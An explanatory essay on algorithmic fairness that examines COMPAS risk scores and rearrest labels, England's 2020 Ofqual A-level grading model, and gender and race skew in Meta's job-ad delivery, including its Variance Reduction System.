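Some philosophers argue that a decision-maker has to care equally about each group, and that unequal error rates are a sign of not doing so. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman points out that error rates depend on the base rate, so a court could weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way for everyone and still have unequal rates. She therefore treats the imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. That seems about right for COMPAS, where the gap was large enough to need an explanation and calibration does not provide one.

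How much the errors matter also depends on what happens to people with high scores. A false positive that leads to a drug treatment course is a mild nuisance or even a benefit, but one that leads to a cell can make someone lose their job. Northpointe designed COMPAS for planning and managing cases, where error rates matter less than at a bail hearing. A score is therefore hard to defend by its statistics alone, because the same figures can be acceptable in a probation office and unacceptable in a courtroom.

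Chouldechova's formula also suggests a remedy that does not involve the software, because the harm depends on the difference in penalty as well as the difference in error rates. If the county replaced those 30 days with a weekly phone call, COMPAS's error rates would be as unequal as before, but the inequality would do much less harm.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both sides in 2016 tested the score against new arrests, but the public interest in bail decisions lies in preventing new crimes. Chouldechova noted that, according to official figures, American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of the other, a score that is fair about arrests may be unfair about crimes.

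If police miss a larger share of White reoffenders than Black ones, a White defendant with a score of 7 is more likely to commit another crime than a Black defendant with the same score, even though both are equally likely to be rearrested. The score would then be too harsh on Black defendants, and a calibration test based on arrests could not detect this.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how many such hidden reoffenders it would take to overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated. In the worst case, 20 were enough, if all of them were White defendants with a score of 8. That case is rather artificial, since there is no reason for them all to have the same score. A more robust result is that COMPAS would fail a calibration test if about 7 per cent of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, whatever their scores.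 Since 39 per cent of White defendants already had a new arrest on record, this would mean that police missed roughly one White reoffender in seven, over and above the share of Black reoffenders they missed.

They also looked at what would happen if the two races reoffended at the same rate and only the arrests differed. The gaps in error rates grew for most of the ways the hidden White reoffenders could be spread across the scores, even though equal base rates remove the mathematical conflict. COMPAS had given many of these people low scores, so counting them as reoffenders would add to its mistakes about White defendants.

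It is harder to establish whether police miss that many more White offenders, and the answer varies by crime. The evidence is strongest for drugs. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell them, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues write that the limited evidence suggests police practice is not a major factor. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) disagree in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, citing studies in which Black suspects were more likely to be arrested for a range of offences.

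Predicting only violent arrests, which are closer to what a court fears, helps less than it should. *Machine Bias* reported that the separate violence score had a false positive rate of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for White defendants. Arrests are also an uneven measure of violence. In the data used by *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), 58 per cent of murders but only 24 per cent of robberies led to an arrest, and the rates differed widely between places. A robber will therefore look safer in a place where police make fewer arrests than an equally active robber elsewhere.

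Comparing people with similar arrest records doesn't solve the problem either, as *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) explains. Suppose two men have one drug arrest each, but police catch members of the first man's group once in every ten offences and members of the second's once in every twenty. The two men probably have very different histories of offending. Anyone who treats them as alike, and finds that they get similar scores, will conclude that the tool is fair. The researchers instead made a rough count of offences by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate, which they estimated from national surveys.

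Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the usual objection to equalising a score's errors, which is that the score becomes less accurate and courts release people they should have detained, who then commit crimes. They reply that this accuracy is measured against arrests rather than crimes. In the Broward data, Black defendants had new arrests at a rate 12 to 19 points higher than otherwise similar White defendants, depending on the method, and standard models trained on those data widened the gap. If much of the gap comes from policing, removing it could make the score better at predicting crime.

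That is possible, but they also acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, nobody can measure the improvement or the supposed downside. The same gap also weakens Northpointe's position, because the company could show that its score was fair in predicting rearrest but not in predicting reoffending, which is what a judge would naturally take "risk of recidivism" to mean.

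### Ten years on

Researchers have not agreed on a measure, and some now think the search was a mistake. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that the 2016 investigation had found no racial gap. COMPAS would still have helped courts jail people for crimes they had not committed, using a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. He argues that fairness measures can help diagnose problems in the wider system but should never be treated as constraints to satisfy. He thinks the focus on disparities has suited vendors, who can pass a bias audit, for example of a hiring tool, without showing that their product works.

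Equal error rates would not settle whether a court should detain people for what they might do. But a court that rejects the score still has to decide whom to release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores did so more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail when the recommendation was against it. Anyone comparing COMPAS with a fair judge therefore also has to consider how real judges decide.

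Courts and parole boards across the United States rely on such scores, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, and the same kind of prediction is spreading inside prisons. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners at selected men's facilities on 1 December 2026. The classification affects how freely a prisoner can move, how closely staff watch him and whether he can take some courses. Recidiviz, a non-profit, supplies the technology, which officials expect to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately.

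Their announcement does not explain how they arrived at that figure. A prisoner would want to know what the system counts as violence, since a fight that staff write up may leave a very different record from one they ignore. He would also want to know how often it wrongly marks people as violent, and whether it does so more often for some groups than others.

Agencies now have more advice on asking such questions than Broward had. In March 2026 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework for deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, describes a follow-up that works through three examples, including a classification tool for state prisons. The task force declines to approve or reject any product in the abstract, because the questions to ask about a technology depend on who uses it, for what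 purpose and on whom. An agency that follows this advice would need to know more than whether the vendor's score is calibrated.

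## Exam grades set to match the national distribution

In England in 2020, a government minister set the objective for a grading model in a published letter, whereas Optum, CarCorp and Northpointe chose their targets in private.

A-levels are the exams most university-bound English pupils take at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities offer places on condition that applicants get certain grades. On 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. Pupils would still get grades, based on what they would most likely have achieved, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to work out how to award them.

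In his letter of 31 March, Williamson told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that standards held and that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual set out good reasons for this in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In earlier studies, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third too high and a sixth too low. In 2020 teachers gave an A or A* to 37.7 per cent of A-level entries, compared with 25.2 per cent in the 2019 exams. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had graded pupils as they would perform on a good day, although some pupils have a bad day in every year's exams. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using teachers' grades unadjusted would have penalised pupils with strict teachers. And the class of 2020 would be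 competing for jobs and university places with pupils from the years on either side.

The first of Ofqual's five aims for its model was to give students the grades "they would most likely have achieved" in the exams. This aim conflicts with the minister's objective, although the two sound alike.

### From a class ranking to a grade

For every pupil in every subject, schools submitted a grade and a place in a ranking of the class. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because people are generally better at comparing two pupils with each other than at comparing one pupil with an abstract standard. The exam boards then did four things for each school and subject:

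1. They took the school's results from 2017 to 2019 and worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade or better.
2. They adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
3. They handed out the resulting number of each grade in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. They moved the grade boundaries across the whole country to bring the national totals into line with a prediction for the subject.

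The second step uses a national table of how pupils with different GCSE results went on to do in the subject. For each grade,

P = c + r(q − p)

where P is the share of this year's class predicted to reach that grade or better, and c is the share who reached it in the past. The national table gives q, the share one would expect from this year's pupils, and p, the share one would have expected from the earlier ones. The adjustment shrinks if GCSE records are missing, because r is the proportion of pupils who have them (the past or present figure, whichever is lower).

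This formula doesn't use the grade the teacher gave. In a class of ordinary size, a pupil ranked fifth would get the same result whether the teacher had given her an A or a C.

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a handful of pupils take a subject, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, which stays low if either number is low:

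H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n_now + 0.5/n_past)

If H was 5 or less, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards combined the teachers' grades with the model's, giving the model more weight as H rose. Above 15, they used the model alone. A school with three Latin pupils this year and nine in the past has an H of 4.5, so all three keep their teachers' grades. A school with 25 physics pupils this year and 75 in the past has an H of 37.5, so this year's grades come from the model alone.

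### A strong pupil at a school with weak results

Suppose a pupil called Leila is in that physics class. None of the 75 earlier pupils got an A*, and three got an A. Leila's GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers have given her an A* and ranked her first. The class's GCSE results are like those of earlier classes, except that Leila has taken the place of a middling pupil. All the GCSE records are available, so r is 1.

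In the table that Ofqual used to illustrate its method, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent of those in the fifth tenth. Leila's presence therefore raises the expected number of A* grades by 0.36, or 1.4 per cent of a class of 25.

| Grade or better | Past pupils | Adjustment for GCSEs | Prediction | Pupils out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.4 | 1.4% | 0.36, so none |
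| A | 4% | +2.9 | 6.9% | 1.7, so two |
| B | 20% | +2.7 | 22.7% | 5.7, so six |
| C | 52% | +1.6 | 53.6% | 13.4, so thirteen |

Leila gets an A. Her GCSE results raise the number of As from one to two, but she would have got the first A anyway, so the pupil ranked second benefits instead. With two pupils like Leila, the expected number of A* grades would have been 0.71, and one of them would have got an A*.

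Neither Leila nor her teachers could have changed this. Her rank is the only fact about her A-level work that enters the calculation, and she is already first. The national adjustment at the end might still have lifted her over the boundary, but that depends on pupils at other schools.

Ofqual knew about pupils like Leila, and estimated in a written statement to MPs that the problem affected about 0.2 per cent of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 at A-level (Ofqual, 2020). Its chair, Roger Taylor, told a hearing that one sign of such a case was a school where teachers had given one pupil a high grade and the rest modest ones (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). But somebody would have to judge whether that pupil deserved the grade, and Ofqual's lawyers advised that adding further rules to the model would be arbitrary.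 Ofqual therefore relied on appeals, and was considering having the exam boards contact pupils who might have a case on results day. Leila would have learned that she had missed her university offer, and then perhaps had a call about appealing.

### Which grades fell

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000 out of 718,276. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of all grades fell by two or more. The model raised about 2 per cent and left the rest unchanged. The share of entries with an A or A* was 27.6 per cent, slightly above the 2019 figure.

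The increase differed a great deal by type of school.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Much of this comes from the rule on small classes. Independent schools have more of them, while sixth-form colleges teach popular subjects to large groups. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In maths, only 9 per cent of schools had such classes, and the share was 0.4 points higher than predicted. Ofqual could have hit its national totals by marking down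 the large classes to compensate, but it decided this would be unfair to them and accepted some inflation instead.

Taylor argued that the model still gave private schools less of an advantage than using teacher grades for every pupil would have. This is compatible with the table, which compares 2020 with 2019. If he is right, teacher grades would have favoured private schools more, but a pupil at a sixth-form college still had good reason to resent the model.

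### An equality test that the model passed

Ofqual also checked the grades in 30 A-level subjects for bias, comparing pupils by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation. It found that the gaps between groups had changed no more than usual since 2018 and 2019. The gap in A and A* grades between pupils from the least and most deprived neighbourhoods went from 7.6 percentage points in 2019 to 7.3 in 2020. The gap between pupils who were eligible for free school meals and those who weren't was 6.7 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020.

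The test was worth running, because teachers might have ranked some groups lower than an exam would have. But the model was built to reproduce each school's past results, so it was likely to reproduce past gaps between groups too. The test mostly confirmed that the model met its specification. It couldn't detect Leila's problem, because a group's average stays the same when one pupil loses a grade and another in the group gains one. It also didn't cover type of school. About 16 per cent of the entries had no data on ethnicity or deprivation. Many of these probably came from independent schools, for which the national records are less complete, as Ofqual's research director Michelle Meadows told MPs.

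Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, put a different comparison to Ofqual. At grade C and above, the model had cut poorer pupils' results by 10.4 points from their teachers' grades, and richer pupils' by 8.3. Meadows replied that the final grade is what affects a pupil's life. Research suggests that teachers are generally more optimistic about disadvantaged pupils, so a larger cut doesn't necessarily mean that the model treated them worse. However, the same research suggests that this is less true of high achievers from poor backgrounds, the pupils most like Leila.

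### How the total can be right and the grades wrong

Taylor gave the Education Committee the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do worse in the exam than they had hoped and get a B. To match a normal year, the model has to give 200 of them a B without an exam.

Suppose nothing distinguishes these students beforehand, so the choice of the 200 is effectively random. The alternative is to give everyone an A. We can then calculate how many grades each policy gets wrong.

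| | Everyone gets an A | 800 get an A and 200 get a B |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded (an exam would give 800) | 1,000 | 800 |
| Students given an A who would have missed it | 200 | 160 |
| Students given a B who would have earned an A | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong grades in total | 200 | 320 |

The policy that matches the distribution exactly makes 120 more mistakes than the generous policy. It also denies an A to 160 students who would have earned one, which the generous policy never does. In general, if each student's chance of the grade is s, matching the distribution gets a share 2s(1 − s) of the grades wrong, and giving everyone the grade gets 1 − s wrong. Matching therefore gets more individual grades wrong whenever s is more than a half. A good ranking reduces mistakes, because teachers can often tell which students are less secure, but some remain because teachers can't foresee who will sleep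 badly or get an unlucky question.

Ofqual's aim and the minister's objective conflict here. The most likely grade for each of the 1,000 pupils is an A, so applying Ofqual's first aim literally would produce 1,000 As. Williamson's letter allowed about 800. Ofqual recognised the conflict at the time. It wrote that giving pupils too low a grade would do far more damage than giving them too high a grade, because the grades were meant to let them move on, and that this might justify more generous results. It weighed this against the minister's direction, the credibility of the grades and fairness to other years, and decided to keep broadly to the distribution and be lenient where it could.

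Exam grades are sometimes wrong too. Ofqual tested the model on the 2019 results and found that it predicted grades about as consistently as two examiners marking the same work. In 51 of 55 subjects, leaving out the smallest classes, it put more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result. But these figures assume that schools rank their pupils correctly, and a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade. Even when the error rates are similar, an exam also differs in kind from a prediction because it gives pupils the chance to earn the grade.

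### "A mutant algorithm"

On 26 August Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase suggests that the software had become something its makers never intended, but Taylor wrote in his statement for Ofqual that the approach had failed to win public confidence even where "it was operating exactly as we had intended".

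The figures support Taylor. Any method that matched the 2019 results exactly, as the minister had asked in the letter, would have had to remove a third of the A and A* grades teachers had given. The model removed just over a quarter, so its grades were more generous than the minister had asked for.

Johnson's explanation had much the same effect as the works-as-designed defence, although he condemned the algorithm where a vendor would have praised it. Both leave out the person who chose the objective, in this case Johnson's own education secretary.

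Ofqual had also warned ministers. According to Taylor, it advised in March that the best option was to hold exams with social distancing, followed by delaying them. Calculated grades were its third choice, and it suggested that a certificate from teachers might be better than an imitation of exam grades. Its paper set out the risks "in very vivid detail". Williamson then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further. His department sat on the board that oversaw the grading project, and Ofqual says it kept officials informed of the risks as they emerged. This is only Ofqual's side of the conversations, but Williamson's letter does contain the order to match earlier years.

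Ofqual was still partly responsible. By law it could have refused a direction that contradicted its duties, which include maintaining public confidence, but it accepted this one as being in students' interests. It also designed the model, including the rule on small classes. It knew this rule would favour private schools but couldn't find a solution. Halfon said that the Royal Statistical Society had offered help but that Ofqual had imposed conditions the society could not accept. Ofqual did consult widely, and 89 per cent of respondents supported its aims. But only 54 per cent agreed that the model should put more weight on statistics than on teachers' grades, the choice that mattered most to Leila.

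Ofqual insisted that the model was not biased, and that is true of the gaps it measured. But Leila could accept every figure in the equality analysis and still object that nobody had marked her work.

### Would a better algorithm have helped?

Taylor concluded in his statement that "a 'better' algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable", because the problem was the data and the nature of the process. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each built a similar model and withdrew it, which supports his view. So does the fact that no adjustment to the formula can identify which 200 students would have had a bad day.

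He is right about most of the 281,000 lowered grades, but a different design could have helped some pupils. Somebody could have reviewed the grades of pupils likely to be in Leila's position before results day, not after. Halfon asked why Ofqual had not done a full trial run in the two months after schools submitted their grades. Taylor said Ofqual had studied the anomalies throughout June and concluded that appeals were the best remedy.

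The larger weakness in Taylor's argument is that it treats the objective as fixed. Even a better algorithm for reproducing the 2019 distribution would have been unpopular. But an objective that allowed, say, twice as much grade inflation would have lowered fewer grades, though it would have put pupils in other years at some disadvantage. Changes outside the model would have helped too. The original plan assumed that disappointed pupils could sit an exam in the autumn and start university in January. Schools stayed closed for longer than expected and nobody arranged for late entry, so many pupils lost their only route to a grade based on their own work.

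### The withdrawal

Scotland abandoned its calculated grades two days before the English results came out. Williamson responded by promising pupils in England that they could appeal using a mock exam result. Ofqual warned him that it couldn't be confident of doing this properly, because few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions and head teachers had already taken the mocks into account when they signed off the original grades.

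According to Taylor, Ofqual agreed rules for these appeals with Williamson's office and published them on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy. The board met at about ten o'clock, and Ofqual took the rules down. Taylor told MPs that by then 85 to 90 per cent of candidates seemed likely to get their teachers' grades through appeals, while a minority with no suitable mock result would not. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided that the only orderly course was to give everyone their teachers' grades.

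The government's guidance page, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), dates the decision to 17 August. Pupils whose grades the model had raised kept the higher grade, as Ofqual explained in its December update, *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). National results were therefore even higher than the teachers' grades that Ofqual had called implausible.

David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said in September that he was getting more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results. Some came from pupils who thought their teachers had marked them too low. They could allege bias or a mistake in procedure, but they couldn't appeal against a teacher's judgement, because there was no exam paper to compare it with. In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, published a review of the models used across the United Kingdom.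 It judged that winning public confidence in any grading model would have been extremely difficult. Ofqual had told ministers something similar before they asked for a model.

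## Job advertisements shown to whoever is likeliest to click

Pupils whose grades Ofqual's model lowered found out on results day, but someone who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know she missed it, so she has nothing to appeal against. On Facebook, which users see an advertisement depends on an auction.

Meta, which owns Facebook, lets an employer write the advertisement, choose a picture, set a budget and pick an audience, such as every adult in a particular state. The employer also picks a goal, which can be to show the ad to as many of those people as possible ("Reach") or to find people who will click on it or apply. Meta then does most of the selecting, because an audience can contain hundreds of thousands of people and the budget covers only a few of them. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025),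 $20 bought about 1,500 views.

Whenever Meta has room to show somebody an ad, it runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response. Usually the advertiser sets only a budget, and Meta bids on its behalf. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's text and picture. Meta calculates all three and does not show them to the advertiser.

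### How a small gap in clicks becomes a large gap in views

Suppose a haulage firm advertises for drivers to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and bids $1 a click for everyone. The software predicts, correctly, that 2 per cent of the men and 1.8 per cent of the women would click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 2 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 1.8 cents in one for a woman's. Suppose too that the best rival ad is worth between 1.7 and 2.1 cents, with every value equally likely.

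| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the audience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would click if they saw the ad | 20 | 18 |
| Value of the ad in the auction | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Auctions that the ad wins | 75% | 25% |
| People who see the job | 750 | 250 |

Women make up 47 per cent of the people who would click, but only 25 per cent of those who see the job, even though the prediction is perfect and the bids are equal. The auction widens the gap because an ad worth slightly less than its rivals gets no views. How much the gap widens depends on the competition. If the rival ads' values had ranged from 0 to 4 cents, the ad would have reached 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women.

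The same lopsided result can occur when men and women are equally interested. Suppose 2 per cent of the women would also click, but other companies pay more to reach women, so the best rival ad in a woman's auction is worth between 1.9 and 2.3 cents. The driver ad again wins 75 per cent of the auctions for men and 25 per cent of those for women.

Predicted interest and price competition skew ad delivery in different ways. If women cost more to reach, price competition pushes every ad with a modest budget towards men, whatever the job. Predicted interest can push one ad towards men and another towards women, depending on what the ads contain.

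### Women who cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, field-tested an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They meant the ad to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because showing ads to women cost more. Many advertisers want to reach young women, particularly those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research centre. Software that looked for the cheapest views therefore showed the ad to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker saw the same pattern on other large advertising platforms.

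Lack of interest can't explain this result, because the women who saw the ad were more likely than the men to click on it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Discrimination through optimization*, then test the price explanation by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. At the lowest budgets, more than 55 per cent of the people who saw the ad were men, and at the highest, fewer than 45 per cent were. An employer could therefore reach a more male audience because its budget was small, and would have no reason to suspect it.

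### What the picture does

Ali and colleagues then held the budget constant and varied the content. The audience that saw a bodybuilding ad was more than 75 per cent male, while the audience that saw a cosmetics ad was more than 90 per cent female. Both ads had the same target audience and ran at the same time, so they faced the same competitors, and price could not explain why one was shown mostly to men and the other mostly to women.

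The picture accounted for nearly all of the difference. The skew was there from the start, so the software had not learned it from men clicking on the bodybuilding picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, though men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

Meta's software was probably classifying the images itself and predicting who would like them. To test this, the researchers made ten pictures, five stereotypically masculine and five feminine, that were about 98 per cent transparent. On Facebook they looked like plain white squares, but a computer could still recover the images. With all American adults as the target, the masculine pictures went to an audience that was roughly 60 per cent male and the feminine ones to an audience that was about 45 per cent male, much like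 the visible versions. Viewers could not have caused this difference by responding to the pictures, because they couldn't see them.

For music, that may be what everyone wants. An ad for a list of the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80 per cent White, and one for hip-hop albums an audience that was 13 per cent White. (Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers targeted registered voters in North Carolina, choosing Black and White voters from different parts of the state, and inferred race from location.)

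Job ads followed the same pattern. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of work, each with five different photographs, using the same target audience and budget for every ad. In the most extreme cases, the people shown ads for lumber jobs were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent White, those shown ads for supermarket cashiers were 85 per cent female, and those shown ads for taxi drivers were 75 per cent Black.

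### Jobs with the same qualifications

Meta could answer that fewer women are qualified to fell trees, and American law lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that rules out this explanation. They advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar skills but were at employers or in trades whose proportions of women differed greatly from each other.

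| Job | More men already do it at | More women already do it at |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (women hold 18% of such jobs in the trade) | A jeweller (women hold 62%) |

The researchers paired ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. They ran both ads in a pair at the same time to the same audience, which had roughly equal numbers of men and women, and repeated each pair on three audiences. In all nine trials on Facebook, the ad for the employer or trade with more women reached a larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference and the ninth showed a barely significant one. The LinkedIn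 result is less certain, because the researchers had to infer sex from location and LinkedIn withheld the location of 31 to 43 per cent of the people reached. Still, it suggests that a company can deliver job ads without this skew.

The experiment rules out differences in qualifications, but women might still prefer working for Instacart to working for Domino's, perhaps because they know other women who work there. To see how far the employer's goal mattered, Imana and his co-authors repeated the Facebook trials with "reach" instead of a goal aimed at finding applicants. The gaps shrank, but for each of the three jobs, at least two of the three trials still showed a significant gap. An employer who picks "reach" has asked for as many people as possible rather than likely applicants, so Meta can't attribute the whole result to the employer's choice of goal.

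Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran simpler tests in more places. It advertised real vacancies on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and found similar biases in all six, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. In Britain, it reported, men made up 96 per cent of those who saw an ad for mechanics and 75 per cent for pilots, while women made up 95 per cent for nursery nurses and 77 per cent for psychologists. These tests lack the controls of the academic ones. But price alone is unlikely to explain why ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for nursery nurses mostly to women, so most of the difference probably came from predicted interest.

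### Relevance, and limits on targeting

Meta has made two main points in its defence. The first, according to IZA World of Labor's *Facebook gets accused of failing to prevent sexist job advertising*, is that its system shows people the job opportunities they would be most interested in.

The second is that it restricts how employers can target ads. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters placed housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in 2019 that American advertisers could no longer target housing, job or credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. Similar limits now apply in Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Meta spokeswoman Ashley Settle told CNN in 2023, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based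 on gender."

Those limits deny the most obvious tools to an employer who wants to keep women out. They have little bearing on the experiments, in which ads aimed at neutral audiences still reached skewed ones. When the American housing department sued Facebook over discrimination in 2019, the company said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played any part. The same year, Ali and colleagues published evidence that it did.

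The relevance defence describes a real benefit, since people would rather see ads they might care about and a small firm gets more replies for its money. But an auction doesn't simply pick out the people who are "most interested". In the haulage example, 18 of the women would have clicked, and most of them never saw the job. They gain nothing from the fact that slightly fewer women than men share their interest. Meta's predictions also draw on what each person does online, so in practice the software might identify some of these women. But a woman who has never thought of driving a lorry has left no trace of wanting to, and she could learn the most from an ad.

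The relevance defence doesn't apply to disparities caused by ad prices. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, women were more interested in the ad than men but saw it less often.

### Who gains from the objective, and who pays

This looks like Optum's case, in which a company picked a convenient target and overlooked the consequences, but Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) doubt that such harm is always an oversight. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, they argue that researchers in AI safety and fairness tend to assume that a provider causes harm by accident, through the wrong objective or poor data, and would fix the problem if given the tools. That view "dismisses the possibility that those design choices may in fact be intentional". A company may know what its objective does to other people and keep it because it is profitable.

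Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. Overdorf and colleagues give the example of Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, which has saved drivers a few minutes by sending heavy traffic down streets unfit for it. Residents of those streets who don't use the app have no obvious way of telling Waze that anything is wrong, and better data about the drivers would not help them.

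The perfectly well-meaning provider that Kulynych and colleagues imagined did harm only by misdescribing what people need. A provider that cares mainly about its own return can do harm even when it describes those needs without error.

Job ads fit this account fairly well. When Meta shows the haulage firm's ad to the people most likely to click, the firm gets more replies for its budget and Meta has a more satisfied customer. The women who would have applied had they seen the ad lose out, and neither company records that loss in its accounts.

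"Intentional" can mean two things here. Nothing in the experiments suggests that anyone at Meta wanted women to miss jobs as mechanics. But Meta did intend to show ads to the people likeliest to respond, and since 2019 it has had good evidence of how that affects job ads. Even if the original harm was an oversight, Meta has since chosen to keep the objective.

Meta's best reply is that the objective also benefits users. Residents get nothing from Waze's shortcuts, but people who miss some ads on Facebook get more relevant ads the rest of the time and a free service that those ads pay for. This is a fair distinction, and it would be a good reason not to abandon relevance altogether, but it is a much weaker reason to target job ads the way Meta targets ads for albums. Meta could keep matching music ads to taste and handle job ads differently, though it would lose some clicks.

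Overdorf and colleagues are also wary of fairness fixes that leave a bad objective in place, since Uber could pay every ethnic group equally and still hold down everybody's pay. That worry applies less to job ads, because seeing a vacancy is usually good for people and showing vacancies more evenly is worth doing.

They put more hope in people defending themselves from outside the system. Some residents reported fake road closures so that Waze would send drivers elsewhere, and a browser extension called AdNauseam clicks on ads at random to spoil the profiles that advertising companies build. A jobseeker could install it, but it wouldn't show her the vacancies she is missing.

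### The Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice alleged discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. It agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it later extended voluntarily to job and credit ads. According to Meta's researchers in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the system is meant to make the people who see a housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it.

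The system first works out an eligible ratio for each group. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and calculates what share of all those views went to, say, women. Once the new ad is running, the system calculates a delivery ratio, which is women's share of the views of that ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

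variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where Σ adds up the groups. For the haulage ad, if men and women normally get equal numbers of views, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.75| + |0.5 − 0.25|) = 0.25. A quarter of the views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

The system then raises or lowers the bid to bring the variance closer to zero. The software predicts which adjustment will help from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. It does not receive anyone's race or sex. To measure the variance by race, Meta estimates each user's race from surname and ZIP code. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the effect is no different from using race or sex directly.

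For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires variance by sex to be no more than 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of ads, and variance by race to meet the same limit in 81 per cent. An outside reviewer checks the figures, but Meta supplies the data and pays the reviewer.

Meta can meet such a target with or without helping women. If it raised the haulage firm's bid for women by a ninth, the ad would be worth 2 cents in every auction, and 750 men and 750 women would see it. If it instead cut the bid for men by a tenth, the ad would be worth 1.8 cents in every auction, and 250 of each would see it. The variance is zero either way, but in the second case women gain nothing and 500 men lose the chance to see the job, which is known as levelling down.

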